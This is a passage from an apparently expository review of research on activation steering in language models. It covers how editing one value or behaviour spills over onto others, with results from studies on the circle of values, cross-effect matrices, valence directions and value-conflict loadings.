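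The study's second experiment is closer to a test of spillover. Abootorabi and colleagues steered a model toward each value in turn and recorded how much more or less often it chose answers expressing each of the other values. The results form a 20-by-20 table, with the steered value in rows and the measured value in columns, which has 380 entries off the diagonal. Each entry is probably noisy, because each value was tested on only 20 questions, a tenth of its 200 examples, so one changed answer moves an entry by five percentage points.

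Some steering directions push harder than others, which raises or lowers a whole row of raw entries. Some values move easily whichever value is steered, which affects a whole column. The researchers subtracted the row and column averages to leave the part specific to each pair, the only part that can show whether spillover follows the circle.

Suppose that steering toward benevolence raises universalism by 12 points and achievement by 6, while steering toward power raises universalism by 8 and achievement by 10. In a table with a row for each steered value and a column for each measured value, both rows average 9, the columns average 10 and 8, and the overall average is 9. The correction subtracts an entry's row and column averages and adds back the overall average. Benevolence's effect on universalism becomes 12 − 9 − 10 + 9 = +2, and its effect on achievement becomes 6 − 9 − 8 + 9 = −2.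 After the correction, steering toward benevolence appears to lower achievement, although the raw effect was a 6-point increase.

The correction also removes any shift in scores that all the values share. Such a shift is likely here because the value-expressing answers usually argue for a proposal and come from people, whereas the neutral ones raise objections and come from a language model. Every direction could therefore contain some "agree with the proposal" or "sound like a person", and steering along any of them would raise the scores on all 20 values. It makes sense to remove this effect, but the general good-bad account also predicts a shared shift, since most people regard most of the 20 values as good. The corrected table is therefore not evidence for or against that account. When the paper describes steering as suppressing opposing values, this may mean only that their scores rose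 less than the others.

On the corrected table, the difference-based methods tended to affect nearby values on the circle more than distant ones. One measure groups the entries by distance on the circle, from one step to ten, and tests whether the average effect declines with distance. A perfect decline scores 1. On Qwen, the four difference-based methods scored between 0.33 and 0.83, and the three output-based methods scored between 0.08 and 0.20. On Llama, the difference-based methods scored between 0.43 and 0.99, while the output-based methods scored below zero, so their effects tended to be larger on distant values than on near ones. With only ten distances, a score under about 0.65 could easily be chance, so the weaker difference-based results are uncertain.

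The score of 0.99 is the most informative number here, because a score that high is possible only if the effect keeps falling nearly all the way round to the opposite side of the circle, with hardly any recovery for values that share a subject but conflict in motive. This favours the circle over similarity of subject as an explanation. But a similarity measure that also registered whether an answer was for or against something might predict the same decline, so the score doesn't rule out the semantic account.

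The researchers conclude that a good match with the circle predicts orderly spillover better than success on the target does, but the evidence for that ranking is weak. Across 14 combinations of method and model, one measure of orderly spillover correlated at 0.84 with the match and at 0.78 with gain on the target. The gap was wider on a second measure, but 14 points are too few to reliably distinguish correlations this close. On Llama, three of the difference-based methods also moved their targets two to three times as far as the output-based methods did, and a stronger push produces larger spillover of every kind. The measure in *Value Alignment Tax* (2026) would help correct for this because it divides the average shift in each other value by the gain on the target. Without such a correction, the Qwen results give the fairer comparison.

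These results are enough to show that two edits can raise the same value in the same model by about the same amount but affect its other values differently, as Hunter and colleagues found in their experiments on traits. Spillover therefore depends partly on the editing method, and a single method can't show how the model's values are related.

*VALUEFLOW* (2026) also supports the link between opposites. It steered models toward or away from two values at once, at a chosen strength for each. When it tried to lower two opposed values together, they did not fall equally, and the models tended to favour one. Steering a broad value through its component values worked about as well as steering it directly. Both results fit a structural account, in which values have fixed relations to each other and to the broader values they make up.

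### Weaker structure after instruction tuning

All the results so far from *Steering Geometry* come from base models. The researchers repeated the comparison with the circle on the *instruction-tuned* version of Qwen3.5-9B, which was trained further to work as a chatbot. The match fell for every method, from 0.51 to 0.33 for SAS, from 0.46 to 0.24 for CAA, from 0.40 to 0.20 for SphericalSteer and from 0.27 to 0.21 for ODESteer. For raw activations it fell from 0.22 to 0.13.

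One explanation is that training a model to be a helpful assistant blurs distinctions between values that the base model learned from human writing. If so, predictions from human psychology should work worst on the models that people actually use. But this comparison covers only one pair of models, and the examples may suit the base model better. The directions come from text that neither model wrote, and a base model continues human arguments naturally, whereas a chatbot has its own style.

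Han, Lim and colleagues (2025), in *Dual Mechanisms of Value Expression*, found the circle's relations in instruction-tuned models using text the models had written themselves. They collected answers to 26,334 questions from real conversations, had another model mark which answers expressed a given value, and took the difference in average activations between the answers that did and those that didn't. The resulting directions for the ten original values had the correlations that Schwartz's theory predicts. Ten broad values are easier to arrange correctly than 20 narrow ones, so the two studies don't necessarily conflict. Instruction tuning seems to weaken the circle but not remove it.

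### A map drawn from the model's own answers

A model's values could have stable relations of their own that differ from the human circle of values. Researchers can test this by learning those relations from the model's answers and checking whether they predict the effects of steering. Kang, Wang and colleagues (2025) did this in *Are the Values of LLMs Structurally Aligned with Humans?* with two small instruction-tuned models, Gemma-2B and Llama-3-8B.

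The study measured 17 characteristics by asking models yes-or-no questions such as "Should I always be nice to others?" An answer scored +1 if it agreed with the characteristic, −1 if it opposed it and 0 if it was unclear. To make the scores vary, the researchers gave each model 100 invented roles, each with a name, gender, job and personality type. They also boosted, one at a time, 25 sparse autoencoder features that were active on the words "your values".

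A standard algorithm used the resulting 2,525 sets of scores to produce a *causal graph*, a diagram with arrows from each value to those it influences. The algorithm starts with every pair of values linked. It deletes a link if the two values are unrelated once others are held constant, then works out the direction of some of the remaining links. Steering that changes one value should also change the values downstream of it, but not the rest.

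For comparison with human theory, the researchers asked GPT-4o to draw a graph guided by Schwartz's theory and common sense. This graph represents human theory only loosely. Of the 17 characteristics, only achievement is the name of one of Schwartz's ten values. The others include anxiety disorder, social cynicism and breadth of interest, and Schwartz's circle of values gives no clear prediction for most of them.

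The test used 25 new roles and new questions. Each number below is the share of cases in which a value's score changed after steering changed another value.

| Model and method | Own graph: should change | Own graph: should not | GPT-4o's graph: should change | GPT-4o's graph: should not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, roles | 0.69 | 0.56 | 0.51 | 0.60 |
| Gemma, features | 0.57 | 0.51 | 0.43 | 0.53 |
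| Llama, roles | 0.57 | 0.47 | 0.45 | 0.50 |
| Llama, features | 0.74 | 0.46 | 0.49 | 0.55 |

The graph learned from the model's own answers was 12 to 25 percentage points better at picking values that would change. Its advantage on values that should have stayed the same was only 2 to 9 points. About half of those values changed anyway, so the graph is far from reliable at predicting side effects.

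GPT-4o's graph did worse than having no graph. In all four rows, the values it marked as likely to change did so less often than the values it marked as safe. The graphs that Gemma and Llama drew of their own values did about as poorly. Plausible reasoning about what the words mean did not help predict these models' spillover. This counts loosely against the semantic account, although neither kind of graph measured similarity of meaning directly.

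The success of the learned graph supports a structural account, but the experiment's design weakens that evidence. The steering wasn't aimed at any particular value. A role such as a female energy manager with an outgoing personality can change many values directly, and on Gemma the roles changed 14.6 of the 17 on average. When two values move together, the role may have moved both without either influencing the other. The features were more selective, changing about four values each, but the same 25 features supplied the data for both the graph and the test. For that data, the graph may encode which values each feature moves and then predict the same movements again.

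The measure of change is also coarse. It counts any difference in a value's average score, in either direction, so the test can't show whether opposed values move apart. Some values may shift under any prompt, and a graph that happened to point arrows at those values would score well without capturing any relation between particular pairs. *Steering Geometry* corrects for this by subtracting column averages, but Kang and colleagues do not.

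Finally, the results are questionnaire answers from models with 2 and 8 billion parameters, which are very small by current standards. Mazeika's group found that consistent utilities emerge mainly in larger models, and a small model's answers to "Should I hang around doing nothing?" may depend as much on the wording as on anything it values. Kang and colleagues list the uniform format and the small number of questions per value as limitations, and suggest repeating the work on larger models. A repeat would be a much stronger test of whether a model's own structure predicts its spillover if the graph were learned from unsteered answers, each edit targeted a single value, and the direction of every change were recorded.

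## Do similar internal directions predict which behaviours shift together?

Kang and colleagues needed about 2,500 sets of steered answers to predict what an edit would affect. Comparing directions would take much less work because it requires no steering. If the directions for two properties point roughly the same way, pushing a model's activations along one also pushes them partly along the other, so both properties should shift. The directions for the circle of human values gave this idea some support. Two studies from 2026 tested it on larger sets of properties and reached nearly opposite conclusions.

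### A piano pushed toward "beautiful"

*Semantic Structure of Feature Space in Large Language Models* (Kozlowski and Boutyline, 2026) starts from a survey in which 1,750 Americans rated 360 words, such as "army" and "city", on 32 scales, including beautiful–ugly, soft–hard and free–unfree. About 24 people rated each word on each scale. The words and many of the scales come from a 1958 psychology study. Researchers using scales of this kind have repeatedly found that three broad dimensions account for most of the ratings: good or bad, strong or weak, and active or passive.

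The researchers found a direction for each scale by recording a model's activations for ten pairs of opposites, such as good and bad or great and terrible, and averaging the ten differences. They then asked the model whether it associated a word, such as "piano", more with "beautiful" or "ugly". They started its answer with "I find piano to be more" and compared the probabilities of the two adjectives as the next word.

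After recording these baseline probabilities, they added the direction for a different scale to one layer's activations at both occurrences of the word in the prompt. The added vector was 33% as large as the activations. They left every other token alone, so the vector couldn't directly force a particular adjective as the next word. It had to work by changing how the model represented the piano.

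Spillover here is the change in an adjective's probability when a word is pushed along a different scale, averaged over all 360 words. It followed the cosine similarity between the two scales in both sign and size. Pushing "piano" toward "beautiful", for example, should make the model likelier to call it soft. Simple geometry would explain this if the model judges softness by how far a word's activations lie along the soft–hard direction. If that direction has a similarity of 0.4 with beautiful–ugly, a push of 0.33 along beautiful–ugly is also a push of 0.13 along soft–hard.

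The pattern appeared in Llama models with 3 and 70 billion parameters, and in two Qwen models. In the 70-billion-parameter Llama, the effects were about ten times weaker, both on the steered scale and on the others. This fits Kozlowski and Boutyline's conclusion that the large model is harder to steer and that its scales are no more independent than the small model's. The choice of layer may also have weakened the effects. Kozlowski and Boutyline steered the large model halfway through its layers, and Gilg and colleagues found that steering a task's tokens in Gemma stopped working after about 42% of the way through.

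Similarity of meaning may not fully explain the pattern. The three main components of the 32 directions explained more than 45% of their variance in the small Llama and more than 33% in the large one, compared with about 9% if the directions had been unrelated. The largest component also matched good versus bad in the human ratings. Much of the spillover could therefore come from one evaluative dimension, with a push toward "beautiful" shifting the piano toward "good" in general. Analysing pairs of scales with little evaluative content, such as soft–hard and fast–slow, separately would help distinguish the two explanations.

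### Sixty-seven behaviours in written answers

Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, studied 67 behaviours in models' full answers, including using analogies, asking clarifying questions, showing empathy and refusing borderline requests. They built a direction for each behaviour from about 50 pairs of prompts, with one prompt in each pair calling for the behaviour and the other discouraging it. They then added the direction to every token of the prompt and the answer.

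Each model answered 96 prompts, from "Book me a flight" to questions about hacking, four times at each of five steering strengths. Another language model scored every answer on all 67 behaviours, mostly on a scale from 1 to 4. The slopes of these scores against steering strength form a *cross-effect matrix*, with a row for each steered behaviour and a column for each measured one. The matrix took about 128,000 answers per model. A behaviour got a row only if steering toward it reliably changed that behaviour.

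| | Gemma-3-4B | Gemma-3-12B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviours steered | 52 | 52 | 47 |
| Pairs with a significant side effect | 33% | 49% | 50% |
| Pairs that affect each other with opposite signs | 39 | 95 | 53 |
| Variance in side effects explained by cosine similarity | 6% | 1% | 19% |
| Variance explained by the best version of similarity | 22% | 23% | 19% |

Steering a behaviour caused 22 to 33 side effects on average. The median significant side effect changed a score by 0.20 to 0.25 points, while a random direction changed scores by only about 0.007. Two halves of the prompts gave similar matrices, with rank correlations of 0.73 to 0.86, so the pattern is not noise. But it does depend on the judge. When one of the researchers rated 15 behaviours without seeing the judge's scores, the researcher and the judge agreed well on only four, so any single entry in the matrix deserves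 some caution.

Cosine similarity explained very little of the matrix, at most 23%. Even that figure is generous, because the researchers tried several corrected versions of similarity and picked the best for each model after seeing the results. One correction helped on both Gemma models but made the forecast slightly worse on Qwen, so they could not have known in advance which version to use. Similarity to the refusal direction, a common safety check, did not predict which edits would make a model refuse less.

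One pattern accounted for about 64% of the variance in the matrix in all three models. Steering tended to make a model either more expansive, with more examples, suggestions and explanation, or more terse. This is the kind of shared factor that the structural account describes, but it has more to do with how much the model writes than with what it values. The same pattern accounted for little of the variation in unsteered answers, where the largest factor carried at most 10%. When the researchers removed the pattern, about half of the significant side effects remained largely intact. Researchers looking for spillover between values in free text therefore need to check that the edit has not just made the answers longer.

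### Side effects that differ by direction

In Gemma-3-4B, steering toward thoroughness made the model disclose uncertainty more often, but steering toward disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough. Among pairs of behaviours that significantly affected each other, 18 to 26% had effects with opposite signs like these. Nearly all of these pairs still had opposite signs when Ong and colleagues retested both effects on separate halves of the prompts. Hunter and colleagues also found that spillover between traits depended on which trait they raised.

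Cosine similarity is symmetric, so it can't predict cases where steering A affects B differently from how steering B affects A. If steering A raises B by 0.3 and steering B lowers A by 0.3, any symmetric measure has to give the same forecast for both effects. The best such forecast is zero, which misses both.

Asymmetry explains only part of the failure. Any such matrix can be split into a symmetric part, which averages the two effects in each pair, and a remainder, which has opposite signs in the two directions. The remainder made up 35 to 41% of the matrix's squared size, so a perfect symmetric measure could have explained up to about 60% of the squared size, or somewhat less if each behaviour's effect on itself is excluded. Cosine similarity explained far less, so it also predicts the symmetric part poorly.

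The researchers' own forecast avoids the problem by treating the steered and measured behaviours differently. It represents the steered behaviour i by its steering direction vᵢ. It represents the measured behaviour j by a probe rⱼ, which learns to recognise that behaviour from the activations four or five layers later. A matrix W, fitted by regression, estimates how activations change between the two layers. The forecast is

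M̂ᵢⱼ = (W vᵢ) · rⱼ

Both W and the probes come from 1,288 to 2,039 ordinary, unsteered answers. The effect of steering toward one behaviour on a second can have the opposite sign from the effect of steering toward the second on the first. For example, suppose W leaves activations unchanged and activations have only two dimensions. Suppose also that thoroughness has the steering direction (1, 0) and the probe (1, −0.5), while disclosing uncertainty has the steering direction (0, 1) and the probe (0.5, 1). Steering toward thoroughness then changes disclosure by (1, 0) · (0.5, 1) = +0.5, and steering toward disclosure changes thoroughness by (0, 1) · (1, −0.5) = −0.5. The two steering directions have a cosine similarity of zero, which would predict no effect either way.

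The researchers checked the forecast on the pairs it flagged, the 10% with the largest predicted side effects. It got the sign right in 68 to 78% of them, compared with 50 to 58% for always guessing the more common sign. Cosine similarity got 66 to 75% right on the pairs that it flagged itself, and the difference between the two methods could be chance. The forecast has a clearer advantage in ranking behaviours by how much a given edit will raise or lower them. Its rank correlations with the measured effects were 0.27 to 0.39, compared with 0.14 to 0.28 for cosine similarity. The forecast also works for behaviours that steering can't reliably change, because it needs only a probe for the measured behaviour.

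The measured behaviour explained 34 to 49% of the variation in the size of side effects, while the steered behaviour explained only 5 to 15%. This is a good reason to subtract the average for each measured behaviour (the column average), as Abootorabi and colleagues did.

Ong and colleagues also predicted each steered behaviour's side effects by copying those measured for the behaviour with the most similar direction. These predictions had a rank correlation of 0.47 to 0.52 with the actual side effects, better than the researchers' own forecast. So two edits with similar directions tend to disturb the same other behaviours, even if their similarity doesn't predict well how each affects the other. Using this method requires having already measured the side effects of many edits.

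### Why the two studies disagree

Kozlowski and Boutyline's model completed a sentence with one of two adjectives, so nothing else took up space in the answer. Ong's models wrote full answers, where behaviours interfere with one another. An answer that lists every uncertainty has less room to be thorough, but a thorough answer may include a few caveats anyway.

The two studies also use directions differently. Kozlowski and Boutyline built the beautiful–ugly direction from words like "beautiful" and "ugly" and then asked the model about those same words, so the direction that changes the property is probably close to the one the model uses to answer. Ong's steering direction comes from prompts that call for a behaviour, and the score comes from a judge reading the finished text, so there is much less reason for the direction to match what the judge scores.

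Truthfulness is another property for which a direction can be good for detection but less effective for changing behaviour. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) reports that a version of cosine similarity that adjusts for how much activations vary in each direction predicts almost perfectly how well a probe trained on one kind of truth works on another (R² of at least 0.95). *Comparing Linear Probes with Mahalanobis Cosine Similarity* (2026) finds that ordinary cosine similarity predicts this much less accurately. Directions specific to one kind of truth changed models' behaviour more effectively than general directions that could detect many kinds.

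Finally, Ong and colleagues tested their measure of similarity more strictly, by fitting the relation between similarity and side effects on some behaviours and testing it on others. Kozlowski and Boutyline plotted all their pairs together. They also averaged over 360 words and over pushes in both directions, which smooths out much of what might make one pair differ from another. Evidence from single pairs is compatible with both studies. *PERSONA* (2026) steered a model toward being nervous and found that it also became more careless, though this change was smaller than the intended one. The directions for the two traits correlated at 0.60.

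### Which case is closer to editing one outcome's value?

Ideally, an edit to the value of a horse would change how the model rates horses without changing how it rates ponies. Neither study measured how changing one item's value affects related items. Kozlowski and Boutyline shifted a word on one scale and then rated the same word on others, which is more like checking whether raising the value of a horse also makes the model rate it as more beautiful. Ong and colleagues changed the model's whole manner of answering.

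Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, came closer to editing values. They wrote 64 activities for Claude Sonnet 4.5, from "be trusted with something important to someone" to defrauding elderly people, and had the model choose between each pair. They used its choices to give each activity an Elo score, the rating used for chess players. They also had the model write stories about 171 emotions, and used its activations on the stories to find a direction for each emotion. Adding the "blissful" direction to the tokens of half of the activities raised their scores by 212 points on average, and adding "hostile" lowered them by 303.

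Here, a direction's correlation with the model's preferences did predict the effect of steering along it. Across 35 emotions, steering changed the activities' scores more when the emotion's activation on the activities correlated more strongly with their original scores (r = 0.85). This agrees with Kozlowski and Boutyline, who also steered only the tokens of the item being judged and then asked for a forced choice.

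However, the experiment can't show spillover to other activities. When the steered half gains, the Elo scores of the unsteered half fall, as win rates do, even if the model values the unsteered activities as much as before. Pairs of unsteered activities contain no steered tokens, so the model's answers to them can't change. As with Gilg's pairs of tasks, a test of spillover would need a third activity in the prompt.

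Training a new value into a model affects every token it reads, which makes it more like Ong's edits, even if researchers measure the result with forced choices, as Kozlowski and Boutyline did. Forced choices should remove most of the effect of answer length but not the asymmetry, since an edit to one value can act through parts of the model that an edit to another doesn't use. For such an edit, similarity probably predicts the sign of the largest changes fairly well but the other changes poorly. In Ong's study, cosine similarity identified only some of the very large side effects, but it gave the right sign for 89 to 95% of those.

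### Do different kinds of good share a direction?

If many judgements depend on one evaluative dimension, comparing outcomes by meaning would miss the most important similarity between them. The most direct evidence for such a dimension is a direction that Lu, Song and Wang extracted from support for political and moral statements. They found it in all eight instruction-tuned models they tested, which had 3 to 72 billion parameters, and steering along it changed judgements of value and sentiment in every one. It also agreed closely with a direction they derived separately from the model's judgements of single words like "gain" and "loss" (r = 0.96).

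That correlation compares the positions of words along the two directions, not the directions themselves. If a model's activations form two clumps, one for "positive" and one for "negative", almost any direction that separates the clumps will give similar positions. The team also took the direction from the last token of the prompt, where the activations already reflect the model's decision, so it may have more to do with saying yes than with valuing things. Lu's group allows for this by calling the direction an axis of both valence (how good something is) and assent. They also found a second component that seemed to track how strongly the model judged, which a single dimension leaves out.

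The emotion directions in Claude show a similar structure. Their largest component correlated at 0.81 with people's ratings of how pleasant each emotion is. Williams (2026), in *Do bots feel bad?*, argues that current tests can't distinguish states like pleasure from preferences, value judgements or role-play. For spillover, the distinction between value judgements and preferences matters most, because a model can represent an outcome as good for someone without being more likely to choose it.

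Berg and Kaiser (2026), in *Language Models Act on Hidden Valence*, tested whether a general good-bad direction changes choices. They built the direction by contrasting first-person passages about states such as contentment and relief with passages about states such as distress and dread. Without any steering, a model wrote short descriptions of two places with meaningless names, such as "Zone K7" and "Zone M2". They then had the model process the same text again while they added the direction only during the passages about one zone, and asked it to choose a zone with the steering off. Although the text was identical in every condition, the model favoured the zone steered towards good, in proportion to the steering strength. Directions for indoor–outdoor, large–small and fast–slow, which were nearly at right angles to the good-bad direction, had smaller effects.

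A general direction can therefore change the value of one thing if the push is applied to that thing's tokens. The value seems to belong to the zone and not to the model's own experience of it. When the passages described a visit by someone called Maya, the push changed the model's choice by about as much, and it also changed the model's prediction of what a person who had visited neither zone would choose.

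The effect was robust in five of the seven models. One of the two exceptions was Gemma-3-27B, where Gilg and colleagues found that steering could control choices almost completely. Berg and Kaiser steered it at layer 31 of 62, after the band of layers where Gilg's steering worked, so their choice of layer may explain the failure.

Their most useful result for predicting spillover comes from comparing versions of OLMo-2-32B saved at different stages of training. The good-bad direction hardly changed between stages, with cosine similarities close to 1. But it had little effect on choices in the base model, and most of the effect appeared after *direct preference optimisation* (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. The same direction can affect behaviour differently at different stages, and comparing directions could not have revealed this.

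*The Value Axis* shows that a preference for one word can act through a general value direction to affect an unrelated task that uses the word. It used DPO to train 50 copies of Qwen3-8B, each to pick one word, such as "grapefruit", from lists. In new sentences, that word's position on the value direction rose about 25 times as much as other words' positions did, so the change was fairly specific. But when told to use the favoured word in naming variables, the models wrote shorter code with fewer comments, just as they did when steered toward high value.

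Unedited models also mix up different kinds of value. Morality mostly affects their judgements of grammar and price, rather than the reverse. Cho, Li and Leshinskaya (2026), in *Value Entanglement*, wrote sentences describing 17 actions, from donating a kidney to selling fake cancer drugs. Each action had four versions with increasing numbers of grammatical errors and four with increasingly expensive objects in the background. People's ratings of grammar and morality were almost unrelated (r = 0.05), but Qwen2.5-7B's correlated at 0.46. On a scale from −10 to 10, the model gave a grammatical sentence about abandoning children at a rest stop −3.77 for grammar, and a grammatical sentence about paying for clean water projects 9.29. Its estimates of the objects' prices correlated more strongly with the morality of the action (r = 0.73) than with the actual prices (0.3 or less).

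Its moral ratings, by contrast, hardly depended on grammar or price. A single dimension could still explain this if it were mainly moral. Bad grammar would then barely move a sentence along that dimension, while an immoral act would move it a long way and change its other ratings too. Moral content did not distort ratings this way in the large closed models, but it did in some smaller ones. For example, GPT-5.4 nano's price ratings correlated at 0.46 with morality.

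To test whether the moral direction caused the confusion, Cho and colleagues reversed each activation's component along it while Qwen2.5-7B rated prices. The correlation with true prices rose from 0.20 to as much as 0.55, and grammar ratings improved too. This suggests that the model had the right information about prices and that moral content interfered with it. However, reversing a component is a stronger intervention than removing it, and removal alone did not give reliable results. If an edit makes a model represent an outcome as more moral, it could therefore also raise the price the model assigns to that outcome. Researchers who measure the worth of outcomes in dollars, as with exchange rates, should check for this effect.

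## Can relations fitted to some choices predict an edit's effect on others?

Comparing directions needs no steering, but it predicts side effects poorly. Another approach uses value conflicts that researchers have already tested, such as honesty against helpfulness and privacy against helpfulness, to predict what should happen in an untested one, such as honesty against privacy. *Constitutional Value Potentials* (Che and Wu, 2026) tests this approach on ten values. The prediction uses no measure of how similar honesty and privacy are in meaning, so its success would support the structural account.

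### One loading for each value

Che and Wu look for an axis in the model's activations that many value conflicts share. Each request puts the model at some position z on that axis, and each value i has a fixed number λᵢ, its *loading*. A conflict between values i and j then has the margin

mᵢⱼ = (λᵢ − λⱼ) · z

A positive margin favours i and a negative one favours j. This is the shared-factor equation from the structural account without the part specific to each outcome. The method allows several axes, but most of the results use one.

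Suppose helpfulness has a loading of −0.5, honesty 0.2 and privacy 0.3. Moving one unit along the axis changes the honesty–helpfulness margin by 0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.7, toward honesty, and the honesty–privacy margin by 0.2 − 0.3 = −0.1, slightly toward privacy.

Fitting the loadings takes three steps:

1. For each conflict with scored answers, train a linear probe to predict from the activations which value an answer favoured, and scale the probe's direction to length 1.
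2. Find the axis that best captures what these directions have in common.
3. Measure how far each direction points along the axis, and choose loadings whose differences match those measurements as closely as possible. Adding the same number to every loading changes no difference, so the loadings must sum to zero.

The value for an untested conflict then follows by subtraction. If honesty–helpfulness measures 0.7 and privacy–helpfulness measures 0.8, honesty–privacy must be 0.7 − 0.8, or −0.1. A small measurement error can change the sign. If privacy–helpfulness had measured 0.65, honesty–privacy would have been +0.05, and the same push would seem to favour honesty.

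### Ten values and sixteen conflicts

The ten values were helpfulness, autonomy, honesty, harmlessness, privacy, fairness, wellbeing, non-manipulation, transparency and compliance. Che and Wu wrote 379 requests that set two of them against each other, such as a request for help removing a wasp nest without a professional. In the main test, each request appeared once with an instruction to prioritize the first value and once with an instruction to prioritize the second. Another language model, Kimi K2.6, scored from 0 to 100 how well each answer preserved each of the two values. The difference between the two scores is the judged margin, which runs from −100 to 100.

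For each conflict, Che and Wu left out its scores, composed a direction from the other conflicts, and tested whether that direction could pick out the answers that broke the stated priority. They measured this with *AUROC*, the probability that a randomly chosen answer that broke the priority gets a higher warning score than one that kept it, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation. The average AUROC ranged from 0.69 to 0.81 across five models with up to 14 billion parameters. They computed AUROC separately for each order of priority, so a direction couldn't score well just by reflecting which order the instruction gave. They also dropped conflicts where the instruction alone nearly determined the answer, which left between 9 and 12 of the 16, depending on the model.

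The composed directions did almost as well as probes trained on the conflict itself when one side was helpfulness or autonomy. They did worse when both sides were protective values, such as honesty and privacy, because the directions for those conflicts align less with the shared axis. Directions for the nine original conflicts that involve helpfulness or autonomy had cosine similarities of 0.33 to 0.65 with the axis, compared with 0.00 to 0.32 for conflicts between protective values. So the axis mostly distinguishes between protecting someone and doing what they ask.

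That might be just a tendency to refuse. Che and Wu tested this with a refusal direction, which predicted violations less well than the composed directions did. The gap was clear in three of the four models where they could make the comparison. Removing the refusal direction from Qwen2.5-7B also left most of the signal in place. But caution is broader than refusal, since a model can answer while adding warnings or suggesting the user see a professional. The persona account also fits these results if the axis runs from an eager assistant to a careful one.

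A second axis might have separated the protective values from one another, but adding one changed AUROC by at most 0.017. It had little chance to help, because four of the five conflicts in that test involved helpfulness or autonomy.

### Steering a conflict without its own data

Che and Wu steered one model, Qwen2.5-7B, at layer 12. They set every token's position along the axis to the same value, 30% of the activations' usual size in one direction or the other, rather than adding a fixed amount. If the usual size were 100, tokens at 2 and −5 would both end up at 30, or both at −30. The requests in this test included no instruction about priorities.

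The *swing* is the average judged margin under the positive push minus the average under the negative one. Across eight conflicts, the composed directions, which used no data on the conflict being tested, gave a mean swing of 42.8 points. This was about a quarter less than the 59.0 from directions fitted to each conflict itself, while random directions gave 3.2. All eight composed directions had the intended effect, although it was small for honesty against wellbeing.

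This result supports the loadings less than it seems to, because every composed push used the full strength and the loadings determined only its direction along the axis. In the example above, the formula predicts that one push moves honesty–helpfulness seven times as far as honesty–privacy, but this experiment did not test that ratio. Seven of the eight conflicts were also between a protective value and helpfulness or autonomy, so always pushing toward caution would probably have got those seven right.

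With one axis, the AUROC test has much the same limit, because AUROC depends only on how answers rank, and multiplying every score by a small positive number doesn't change the ranking. In Qwen2.5-14B, the loadings for honesty and privacy differed by only 0.007, yet the composed direction reached an AUROC of 0.93 on the conflict between them.

A stricter test would steer the model once and check whether each conflict's shift is proportional to its difference in loadings, just as a change in a prize's value should change a lottery ticket's value in proportion to the chance of winning. Che and Wu steered ten conflicts along one shared axis, so they have most of the data for this test.

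### One push, many conflicts

Their most useful experiment for studying spillover applied the direction fitted to each of ten conflicts to all ten. In 86% of the 90 cases where a direction fitted to one conflict was applied to another, the swing was above 10 points. The shared axis moved the conflicts by 52.1 points on average, slightly more than the 50.4 points from each conflict's own direction.

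A developer who steered this model to favor privacy over autonomy would therefore probably also change how it trades harmlessness against helpfulness. This resembles the single axis of expansiveness behind many of the side effects that Ong and colleagues measured, though the axis here has more to do with values than with length.

Several things could have inflated the agreement between conflicts. Kimi K2.6 supplied the scores that Che and Wu used to fit the directions and also judged the steered answers. If it scores any cautious answer highly on honesty, privacy and wellbeing, its scores for different conflicts will move together even where a human reader would see a change in only one. A second judge or a sample of human ratings would help check this. The judge also often scored unfinished text, because answers stopped at 300 tokens and 54% of them reached that limit in the experiment that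 varied steering strength. Loss of coherence is less of a concern, because the effect remained when Che and Wu kept only the most coherent answers.

The steering results may not carry over to other models either. In experiments by Gilg's group, steering along a preference direction worked on Gemma but failed on a larger Qwen model. In an earlier version of their study, which used a different fitting method and six values, Che and Wu successfully steered Qwen2.5 at three sizes, but they had to choose the layer and strength separately for each.

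### Wrong signs

Before collecting data on six conflicts between protective values, Che and Wu predicted the direction of each from the ten conflicts they already had. They correctly placed non-manipulation above wellbeing in the two larger Qwen models. But they got honesty against privacy and fairness against privacy the wrong way round. If the predicted direction were used, a push meant to favour honesty over privacy would favour privacy.

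Privacy appeared in only one of the original conflicts, against autonomy. A prediction for honesty against privacy therefore had to follow a chain, such as honesty to wellbeing to autonomy to privacy, and an error in any link carries into the prediction. In Mistral-7B, the least reliable link seems to have been honesty against wellbeing, whose direction depended on 9 to 27 answers that went against the usual outcome.

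More data helped, but unevenly. When Che and Wu repeatedly resampled the requests, the original ten conflicts gave the wrong sign for honesty against privacy in 88% of resamples on Qwen2.5-14B. Adding all the other conflicts gave the right sign in 97% of resamples on that model, but in only 64% on the 7-billion-parameter version and 51% on Mistral, which is about chance. So the method is least reliable on conflicts between values that researchers have rarely compared, where it would be most useful.

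A model may also have no single set of loadings. At any one position on the axis the margins have to add up, which rules out cycles. The formula can still produce a cycle across separate requests, because each request has its own position, but then the loadings alone don't determine which value will win. Chawla and colleagues, who found such cycles, also estimated how many separate orderings each model's choices reflect. On dilemmas about whom a runaway car should hit, they estimated one for Gemma 4 31B, nearly two for Gemma 3 12B and almost five for DeepSeek-R1 14B. One set of loadings might therefore describe Gemma 4 31B's choices well but DeepSeek-R1 14B's badly.

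### Moving along the axis and changing a loading

This kind of steering changes z, the model's position, and leaves every loading as it was, so even with perfect signs it would not be a targeted edit. Raising the value of honesty alone would mean changing honesty's loading. The table compares the two changes, using the example loadings and starting from z = 1.

| Margin | Before | Push to z = 2 | Raise honesty's loading by 0.3 |
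|---|---|---|---|
| Honesty over helpfulness | 0.7 | 1.4 | 1.0 |
| Privacy over helpfulness | 0.8 | 1.6 | 0.8 |
| Honesty over privacy | −0.1 | −0.2 | 0.2 |

The push doubles the margins in all three conflicts, including the one that doesn't involve honesty, and leaves honesty further behind privacy. Changing the loading affects only the two conflicts that involve honesty, and it puts honesty ahead of privacy.

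With one axis, no push can reproduce the change in the last column. With more axes, a push could do so by being at right angles to the differences between all the other values. For ten values this generally takes nine axes, and Che and Wu tested at most two. Their study therefore gives fairly good evidence that many value conflicts share an axis, at least where one side is helpfulness or autonomy, but no evidence that anyone can change one value alone.

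### Changing a number in the formula

Two other studies did try to change a number inside a fitted formula. Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, offered twelve models a choice between investments with stated returns and risks. They fitted one risk-aversion number to each model, and every model turned out to be risk averse. The textbook formula for such choices is

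V = r − (γ/2) · s²

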